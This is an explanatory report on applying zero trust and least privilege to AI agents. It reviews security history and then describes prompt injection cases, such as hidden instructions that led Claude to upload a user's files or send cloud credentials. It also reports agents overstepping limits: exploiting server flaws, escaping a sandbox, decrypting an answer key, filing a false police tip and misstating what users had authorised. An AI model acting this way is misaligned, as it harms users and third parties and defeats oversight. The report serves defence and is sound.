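# Zero Trust for AI Agents: Treating Third-Party Model Software as Untrusted by Default

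## What are zero trust and an AI agent?

Zero trust is a computer security principle that no person or program should get access to a file or service merely because of where it runs or who made it. Each request must be justified separately, and it grants only the access the task needs. Security managers at large companies developed the idea in the 2000s for corporate networks. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands, to complete a task. Agents raise the same security problem on people's own computers, because they usually run with all the owner's permissions even though most of their software comes from third parties.

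### From a request to a changed file

Suppose a user types "tidy my invoices folder" into an agent. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that passes information to the model and executes the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents use the same core loop. The harness assembles a long text, called the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note on what the agent has permission to do, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which typically runs on the provider's servers.

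The model can only return text, so to act on files it produces a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in the invoices folder. The harness runs that command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next tool call might open a file named "scan_0043" to find its date, and the one after that might rename it and move it into a folder for March. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message ("I sorted your invoices by month") instead of a tool call, and control returns to the user. Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, so one sentence from the user may set off hundreds of actions. Along the way, the harness sends the contents of every invoice the agent opens to the company that hosts the model.

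The model and the harness are only part of an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also counts external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows among the components. For most users, nearly all of these are third-party model software because someone else supplied them. Not all the components operate under the same restrictions. Codex can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) inside a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, but Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that users add through MCP, a common standard for connecting outside services to an agent, have to supply their own guardrails.

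### Inherited rights

When the harness tries to open a file, the operating system checks which account the program is running under, but generally not who wrote the program or what task it is working on. Because the user started the agent, it runs under the user's account and can open almost anything the user can. These permissions are its inherited rights. An agent tidying invoices needs only one folder, but its inherited rights also cover tax returns, family photographs, work documents and files that hold passwords, and they usually include an open connection to the internet.

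Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs on the user's machine with access to files, shell and network. Anthropic argues that coding agents would be of limited use without this access. Claude Code does have restrictions, but it starts with broad access and the restrictions narrow it.

The problem is much older than AI. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes the danger of running a "borrowed program", one written by somebody else. Such a program "can exercise all the capabilities in the domain of the borrower", so anyone who runs it has to place some trust in its provider. An AI agent is a borrowed program in this sense, but its provider does not fix in advance what it will do.

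### Prompt injection

An agent's inherited rights are more worrying because people other than the user may be able to direct it. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same prompt, so text in that material can act as instructions. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the content should carry, but no mechanism forces the model to respect the label. Anthropic notes more generally that, because models are probabilistic, defences inside the model influence what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do.

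Prompt injection is text that reaches a model and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type telling the model to gather the other files in the folder and send them to a certain address. The user wouldn't notice the line, but the model would receive it along with the date and the amount due.

Something similar has happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. In a case an outside party reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Security specialists call this indirect injection because the instructions arrive through something the agent reads. Web pages and emails can carry such instructions just as well.

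In direct injection, the text arrives through the user. During an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work. It included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The researchers ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic observes that because the employee had pasted the prompt in good faith, a filter checking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag.

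### Least privilege

If no one can guarantee whose instructions an agent will follow, its permissions should limit what it can do when it follows the wrong ones. The standard formulation of this principle, called least privilege, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to inspect when a privilege is misused. In the invoice example, least privilege would mean permission to read, rename and move files in one folder and to connect to the model's provider, with no access to the rest of the disk or the rest of the internet.

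Two more of their eight design principles recur throughout the rest of this report. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let someone in, and quite possibly nobody notices. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object, and being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

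They also had outside suppliers in mind. One of their examples is a file-sorting program from a contract software house, which is similar to an invoice-tidying agent. The program must read the data to be useful, but the buyer cannot be sure that it makes no illicit copy unless someone has audited it completely. Banning outside software would be too expensive for most organisations. Their alternative was confinement, a term they took from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, which means letting the program read the data but preventing it from passing the data on. They doubted that anyone could achieve this perfectly on a shared machine, because a program can signal to the outside in subtle ways, such as varying how heavily it uses memory.

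### How zero trust got its name

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about single computers that many people shared. When companies connected their machines to the internet in the 1990s, they mostly relied on a firewall at the edge of the network. Opposition to this approach began in Britain, among security chiefs at companies such as Royal Mail, BP and the chemicals firm ICI. They called themselves the Jericho Forum, after the city whose walls fell. *World without frontiers*, by Howells, dates the group's official founding to January 2004, after informal discussions that started in the summer of 2003.

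They called what was happening "de-perimeterisation", a term that Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace to a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail. Simmonds (2004), one of the founders, wrote "Border Security is obsolete" on an opening slide of *De-perimeterisation*. The Jericho Forum later issued eleven "commandments", and the 2007 version already contains much of what people now call zero trust. The first is that an asset is easier to protect the closer the protection sits to it. The sixth is that people, processes and technology must have declared levels of trust before any transaction takes place.

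John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust". Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, criticized the practice of labelling the internal network "trusted" and the external one "untrusted". His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a software supplier to the American credit bureaus, who sold criminals access to credit reports. The thefts continued for two years after Cummings left the job, and the US government put the number of stolen identities at about 30,000. Kindervag recommended that companies treat all network traffic as untrusted, secure every connection regardless of location, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log everything. The report changed the old motto "trust but verify" to "verify and never trust". Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* uses the now familiar wording, "Never trust, always verify",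 and dates the concept to 2009.

Little of this was new, in Spencer and Pizio's judgement. Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote, and the technologies were largely the same. The new name added a simple picture of security as mistrust, which vendors could sell. The term became official vocabulary a decade later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Special Publication 800-207 in August 2020, and in May 2021 President Biden gave federal agency heads 60 days to plan for adopting zero trust.

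### NIST's definition and tenets

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) has become the common reference point. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for reducing uncertainty in enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions", on the assumption that the network is already compromised. "Least privilege" is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule. "Per-request" means that approving one request does not approve the next. Assuming a compromised network means planning as though the attacker has already got in. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying these ideas.

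The document then sets out seven tenets. In plain terms:

1. Treat every source of data and every computing service as a resource that needs protection.
2. Secure all communication, and give no credit for being on the company's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with the fewest rights the task needs.
4. Decide by a policy that takes account of circumstances, such as who is asking, from what device, with what software and at what time.
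5. Monitor the condition of every device and program, and trust none of them inherently.
6. Verify identity and permission before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating while the access lasts.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal, and concede that an organisation may not implement all of them fully. The third is looser than the definition because it applies to sessions rather than individual requests, and it allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently". This difference is considerable for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit the stale approval later.

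NIST also wrote for organisations with security departments, which a person at home with a laptop doesn't have. The definition still fits agents, because NIST calls whoever requests access a "subject", a term that covers applications and other non-human entities as well as people. An agent can therefore be a subject separate from the user who launched it, with its own permissions.

### Checkpoints and the space behind them

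NIST's model has two main components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection to the resource. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the necessary commands to the enforcement point. In the invoice example, the decision point would check a tool call to move "scan_0043" and find that the policy allows moves within that folder, so the enforcement point would let the operation through. If the agent tried to open the user's tax returns, the decision point would deny the call and the enforcement point would block it.

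Every checkpoint has an implicit trust zone behind it, an area where everything is trusted because it has passed the checkpoint. Rose and colleagues use an airport as an example. Passengers go through security screening and then wait near the gates with staff and aircrew. Everyone in this boarding area is trusted, so it is the implicit trust zone. The screeners can't control what happens past the checkpoint, so the zone should be as small as possible. Moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting shrinks the zone.

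On an ordinary personal computer, the user logs in once, and from then on nearly every program running in the account can reach nearly every file in it without another check. An agent that inherits the user's rights has the same access.

The "zero" in zero trust refers to this implicit kind of trust. Zero trust still allows access. NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), covers 19 example systems built with commercial products and describes an architecture that "enables secure authorized access". Someone who wants an agent to tidy the invoices has to let it open them. The agent gets that access because the task requires it, but only to the invoice folder and only until the job is done. It can still do harm inside the folder. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude in Cowork could damage whatever is in the folder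 the user has chosen to share.

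## How does zero trust differ from perimeter security?

Perimeter security checks people and devices when they enter a network and then largely trusts them. A company puts a firewall between its network and the internet, asks employees to log in, and gives anyone who logs in access to many files and services. Zero trust instead checks people and devices at each file or service.

| | Perimeter security | Zero trust |
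|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The network as a whole | Each file, service and device |
| What earns trust | Being inside the network | Proof of identity and a need for the particular resource |
| When the decision happens | Once, at the entrance | Before each session or request, and again while the access lasts |
| What an intruder can reach | Most of what is inside | Whatever the stolen account or device may use |

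The biggest practical difference comes after a break-in. Rose and colleagues call lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one machine to others on the same network, one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. A perimeter firewall is poor at spotting attacks from inside the network and cannot protect employees at home or data in a cloud service.

Suppose a criminal steals the password of someone in human resources. Under perimeter security, the criminal can log in and explore much of the network. Under zero trust, the criminal can reach the employee database and little else. Rose and colleagues concede that zero trust doesn't block this access, because the account has a legitimate right to the database, so they also suggest watching for unusual behaviour. If an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day opens more than 100, the system can raise an alert.

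In practice the two approaches overlap. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of both for an indefinite period.

### Computers and phones

A desktop account works much like an office network behind a firewall, because the programs inside it inherit the user's rights. *Survey of Real-World Process Sandboxing* (Niemi, 2024) describes how operating systems historically restricted the human user and treated every running program as the user's fully authorised agent. Early Unix, whose design shaped both Linux and macOS, guarded against malicious users but not against a malicious program that a trusted user had started.

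Desktop systems have since added some limits on what apps can access within a user's account. On a Mac, Apple protects Desktop, Documents, Downloads and some other areas from all apps, and the user decides which apps can access them. But the Mac does not require every program to run in a sandbox. *Sandboxing on macOS* notes that Apple's other platforms do require this of third-party apps.

Phones separate programs much more thoroughly. Android keeps apps apart using the old Unix separation between users. Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes how each app gets its own user ID, as though it were a different person with an account on the phone. By default, the core of the operating system blocks one app from reading another's data. iPhones achieve a similar result by giving each third-party app its own home directory and letting it reach other information only through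 operating system services, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*.

Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019), in *The Android Platform Security Model*, call the underlying rule multi-party consent. An action should go ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. They contrast this with traditional operating systems, which focus on what the user may do. Android also lets people install apps from any source without central vetting, so it can't rely on an app's maker being reputable, which is close to zero trust.

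The phone model doesn't fit agents well, though. Most phone apps work mainly with their own data, but a coding agent works on files that other programs created, using tools that other people wrote. It would be useless if it could open only its own private folder.

### A query to the production cluster

A developer's account in Eficode's *Don't let AI Coding Agents inherit your trust* illustrates the difference. The developer had asked a coding agent to study some scripts and work out how to repackage them for Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines. While checking on the agent, the developer noticed that it was running kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, against a production cluster, one that runs live services.

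This caused no damage, but the agent could have read the cluster's secrets and sent them elsewhere. Nobody had attacked the agent. It was looking at a real cluster to understand the scripts, which the developer thought was perfectly reasonable.

Under the perimeter model, every check worked as intended. The developer had logged in, and the cluster credentials were on the machine. Because the agent ran under the developer's account ("Same user, same trust," as Eficode puts it), kubectl could use those credentials and the cluster accepted them.

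Zero trust on the company network alone might not have changed the outcome. The agent's query would have passed even if the cluster had demanded credentials for every request, checked that the laptop had the latest updates and confirmed that it was a normal working day. Rose and colleagues also suggest checking whether the requesting application is on an approved list, but the agent used kubectl, an ordinary tool for this kind of work. To block the query, the system would have to treat the agent as a separate subject and apply its limits to every program it starts.

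With that separation, the agent's task of studying scripts means it may read the scripts folder and perhaps write its results to a new one. It can't access the credentials file, so when it runs kubectl, the command has no credentials to present, and the sandbox blocks the connection. If the agent needs to see a cluster, the developer can grant it access to a test cluster, or permission to read the live one without its secrets, until the task is done.

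After this incident, the developer started using a sandbox with a written list of what the agent could access, and was surprised by how many attempts it blocked. Routine steps such as downloading software components touched unrelated folders, and file searches drifted towards files that held credentials. This is one developer's account, and it gives no counts. Most of the attempts were apparently innocent, but the agent presumably had the same access in earlier sessions, when nothing blocked it or recorded what it opened.

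### Rules without an administrator

Unlike most people, the developer in this case knew which files held credentials and how to write a policy. Rose and colleagues' tenets do not apply to "anonymous public or consumer-facing business processes".

Zero trust requires a good deal of administrative work. An organisation first lists its devices, users and business processes. Administrators then write access rules for each resource and correct them during a tuning phase, when the system wrongly refuses some requests. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build the example systems for its zero trust practice guide. At home, the person who would write an agent's rules is also the one who wants it to finish a task quickly, such as sorting invoices, and nobody else is there to overrule a careless decision or read the logs.

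A platform's maker can do part of this job, as it does on phones, where owners never have to write a rule separating their banking app from their games. Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that an operating system must not leave technically detailed security decisions to users who lack the skill to make them. But good defaults can't settle everything, since the maker can't know which folder a user wants tidied today, although it can block every agent from password files.

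### Which side needs protection

Rose and colleagues discuss sandboxes for nearly the opposite purpose. In what they call device application sandboxing, a company runs a vetted application in a virtual machine, container or other compartment on an employee's device. The compartment protects the application from the device, which may be infected. The policy enforcement point accepts requests from the vetted application and refuses those from other applications on the device.

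Agent isolation has to protect the device from the application, which is what "sandbox" usually means. Niemi defines a sandbox as protecting the host system from an untrusted application, and adds that protecting the application from the host is not a goal. A trusted execution environment protects the application from the host by running trusted software in a protected part of the processor.

The same virtual machine could serve either purpose. A company that copied NIST's arrangement for an AI agent would make the agent the privileged program, the one whose requests the company's systems accept. An agent's sandbox should instead give the agent less access than the user's other programs have.

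A virtual machine also does not, on its own, protect the system inside it from the applications running there, as Niemi points out. If someone copies a password file into the virtual machine along with the invoices, the agent may well be able to read both.

### The confused deputy

Much of zero trust consists of verifying identity, but an agent with the wrong instructions can still have a valid identity. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy because somebody else gets it to misuse its real authority.

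The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from the late 1970s. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language. It stored these in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

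The same folder contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Checking identities would not have helped, because the customer and the compiler were both genuine and the compiler had permission to write in that folder. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using.

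The obvious fixes also had problems. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to the system folder, because someone might have a legitimate reason to send output there. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever a new sensitive file appeared. At one point, Hardy's rule for when a program could open a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was the capability, which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler. File pickers on phones work similarly. When the user picks a document, that choice identifies the document and gives the app permission to open it.

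*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a modern office example. An employee with no access to the human resources database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. On a personal computer, an agent usually has no more rights than its user, and whoever wrote the text it reads is the one who benefits from confusing it. For example, a supplier who cannot open the user's tax returns could hide instructions in an invoice for the agent, which can open them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of problem as an authorized agent being used in a way that was not intended.

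David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable". Engineers could fix Hardy's compiler by making each file operation use the right authority, but they cannot make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. David C therefore recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do. Designers should assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the model can call.

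David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Taken literally, this would make the invoice task impossible, because a supplier has no right to rename files on the user's computer. A workable version would let the agent rename invoices while it reads them, but deny it any tool that could do serious harm.

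Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) apply the same criticism to zero trust in *Attestation is All You Need*. They argue that existing zero trust systems check who is asking and in what circumstances, but not whether the agent is still doing its task. They study agents on the large shared computers that scientists use, where a hijacked agent passes authentication because its credentials are valid, and passes authorisation because the user is allowed to open the files it requests. They propose deriving limits from the task, such as which folders and internet addresses the agent may use and how much data it may send, and monitoring whether the agent stays within them. In their tests, these limits alone detected 75% of attacks.

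This criticism applies to the identity checks more than to zero trust as a whole, because least privilege still limits what a misdirected agent can reach.

Even tight limits on where an agent can send data don't prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies capabilities to AI agents and proves that they can stop an agent from sending data to outside destinations it has no permission to use. It also proves that a capability-based monitor that checks neither what the agent sends nor how much cannot prevent leaks through a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. The attack on Claude Cowork used a similar channel, since the stolen files went to Anthropic's own service, but into the attacker's account.

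### Is a sandbox just a smaller perimeter?

A sandbox may look like perimeter security on a smaller scale because it has a boundary and the program moves fairly freely within it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, classify some forms of isolation as perimeter-based, including trusted execution environments and output filters, because these create trusted zones. They argue that under zero trust, every data request, tool call and message between models needs its own check.

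Rose and colleagues acknowledge that although many definitions of zero trust stress removing the large outer perimeter, most still rely on smaller boundaries such as "micro-perimeters". One of their own approaches, micro-segmentation, places a single resource or a small group of related ones behind its own gateway. Their aim of "shrinking implicit trust zones" allows for boundaries as long as each encloses little.

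A sandbox also takes privileges away from the software inside it, whereas the old office network gave extra privileges to anything connected to it. But the objection is right about badly configured sandboxes. If a sandbox contains the user's whole home folder and has an open internet connection, it has the main flaw of the old office network, because its outer boundary does nothing to separate the files within it. Rose and colleagues similarly note that a single gateway guarding a whole data centre may not be able to protect each resource individually.

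Li and colleagues describe how this can happen on scientific computers, which typically grant access by user rather than by project. A scientist who works on three projects gives an agent access to all three sets of data, and a malicious file in one project can direct the agent to the other two. A separate sandbox for each project would keep the data apart, though the scientist would have to set up all three.

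## Why distrust an agent from a reputable company?

The case for zero trust depends on whether companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft can predict what their own software will do. It doesn't require suspecting them of harming their customers, which they have strong reasons to avoid.

When most software misbehaves, a careful maker can usually find the cause and fix it. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an essay by Microsoft's chief executive, argues that makers of AI models lack this ability. Engineers could trace a traditional program's behavior to specific code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or to particular weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

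A well-meaning company can teach a model something it never intended. Anthropic's models learn to operate a computer partly by practising in simulated environments that reward them for completing tasks. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's technical report on those models, about half of these environments rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Some rewarded guessing login credentials, and the habit spread to other situations. Older models couldn't find the loopholes, and Anthropic didn't check again when more capable models arrived.

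Anthropic divides the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. All three remain even when the agent's maker acts in good faith.

### User misuse

Users can direct an agent to do harm through malice or carelessness. Malicious users mostly threaten other people, while careless users might tell the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand.

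The phishing exercise of February 2026, in which Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, is partly relevant here. An attacker wrote the prompt, but an employee launched it, believing a colleague wanted help. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

The 25 runs all used one prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked once somebody had fallen for it, not how often phishing succeeds. When staff later shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read the chat. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

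### Model misbehaviour

Sometimes an agent does harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around fee or access-token requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

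The case that drew the most attention involved an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described the homicide and included a police tip form, which Claude filled in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

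Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data, or sending destructive content. The company said these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults applies here, because a list of prohibitions permits anything its author forgot to prohibit. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

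Good test results don't guarantee that an agent will behave well. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped resorting to blackmail in Anthropic's tests and had perfect scores on its evaluations of agentic misalignment, which look for agents that turn against the people they work for. Yet one of these models, when asked to make up tasks for random websites, sent a false witness statement to the police, apparently because it found a form to fill in. Few people would ask an agent to do this, so the incident is weak evidence about how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

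Anthropic finds that stronger models make fewer mistakes, such as misreading a situation, but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and one recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

### Outside attackers

Outsiders can attack an agent, sometimes without fooling the model, through the files it reads, the tools it uses or its network connections. In one prompt injection attack, a malicious file in Claude Cowork led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account.

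Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them allowed an attacker's code to run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a software project to review someone's changes, and the project includes a settings file for Claude Code. Claude Code read such files as it started up, and a setting in the file could make it run a command before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

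This was an ordinary programming mistake in the harness, and Anthropic fixed it by making the harness wait for the user's answer. No improvement in the model would have prevented it. Anthropic concludes from this and other failures that the established isolation software it uses has been dependable, and that the weakest parts have tended to be those it built itself.

### What else the user has to trust

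A reputable company can vouch for its own model and harness, but an agent usually includes parts from other suppliers as well.

| Part of the agent | Why it requires trust |
|---|---|
| Model files | Some formats can run code as soon as a program loads them |
| Harness | It carries out the model's requests with the user's inherited rights |
| Plug-ins | They can add instructions, tools and commands that run automatically |
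| Local tools | Their code runs on the user's own machine |
| Remote tools | Their operators can change them after the user has approved them |
| Intermediaries | They can read what passes between harness and model, and alter it |

Model files pose a risk to people who download a model and run it themselves. Files in Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Newer formats that store only numbers avoid this. People who use a model on the provider's servers never load the file, but they have to trust the provider with their prompts.

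Local tools are easier to check than remote ones. Anthropic points out that a user can read a local tool's code and keep to a version known to be safe, whereas a remote tool's behavior can change at any time. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises people to treat all others as untrusted and try them on fake data first.

A legitimate tool can still expose an agent to harmful content. A connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, may pass every malware check and still load a page containing an attacker's instructions into the prompt. If the agent saves those instructions in its long-term memory, it reloads them each time it starts.

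Intermediaries are easy to overlook. Some people use several companies' models through one relay service, for convenience or a lower price. In the invoice example, the relay would receive every invoice the agent opened. It could also replace a harmless tool call in the model's reply with a harmful one, which the harness would execute as though it came from the model.

The user may not know which model is acting. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, they can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that in one set of prompt-injection tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8. The review suggests letting users choose to have the task fail rather than pass to a weaker model.

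### Models are getting harder to fool

The best argument for trusting a reputable company's agent is that its models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which up to 92% of attacks succeeded against some competing models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* cover later models.

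| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% after 1 attempt, 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
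| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | None in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 2.64%, or none with automatic approval switched on | *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't support a ranking. The hundred attempts against Opus 4.7 were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed tactics after failures. The clearest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same Gray Swan test, where the attack success rate fell by nearly two thirds. Fable 5.1's browsing figure is higher mostly because it falls back to older models, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

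Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* has a section headed "Prompt Injection Is Approaching Solved", which argues that people can now safely assume in practice that nobody will hijack their agents this way, but adds that this could change at any time. OpenAI has been less hopeful, conceding in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 measured resistance only to known attacks on one kind of connection.

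Serious misbehaviour also seems to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using automatic checks to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

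Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this isn't the chance that an agent with internet access will break into something, because Claude had no internet access in many of the transcripts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. The search found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That rate isn't a good guide to everyday use either, because the tests were hacking exercises and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The first search also missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

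New models are not always safer than their predecessors in every respect. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, the model worked around restrictions or misstated what the user had authorised in order to finish a task. The LessWrong review treats this as a kind of failure that should never happen.

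### What a low rate means across many uses

If each attack independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 attacks and 63% for 1,000.

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks on one target succeed. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts that 99% of targets would be compromised within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%. Presumably some targets are much harder than others, and an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one.

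If a million people used agents and each agent read one malicious document a month, a success rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 successful attacks every month, whether or not the attempts were independent of each other. Any one person would face a risk of roughly 1.2% a year, but an attacker who sends the same invoice to a million people doesn't need to know whose agent will follow the hidden instructions. The numbers of users and documents are invented, and the real number of malicious documents could be far lower or higher.

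Benchmark rates may also make a model look safer than it is, because attackers will concentrate on whatever works. Attackers are also getting more help from AI. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, mentions a November 2026 report by Google's threat researchers on the first known cyberattack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

An agent's risk depends on both how often it fails and its blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic expects the blast radius to keep growing. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and it now grants that access routinely. People give an agent more access because it is reliable, but an agent that fails a tenth as often and can do a hundred times the damage is more dangerous overall.

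If an agent tidies invoices, a 0.1% failure rate would be acceptable if the worst outcome were a few misfiled invoices. That rate is harder to accept if the agent can also reach tax returns and saved passwords. The maker has most of the control over the failure rate, but the damage depends largely on what the agent can reach.

### The model as an insider

Companies already give important access to capable people who are usually, but not always, reliable. In October 2026, Nadella proposed treating AI models the same way, as insider risks, "Not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Neely reports that Nadella repeated the comparison in Sydney the following month, saying that each agent, like an employee, needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

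Businesses can't fully predict what their employees will do, so they have long limited what each one is authorized to do. In Neely's example, a bank doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account, because ability doesn't confer authority. Nadella makes the same distinction when he urges companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In this view, the customer is still responsible for what a model does, whatever assurances the provider gives.

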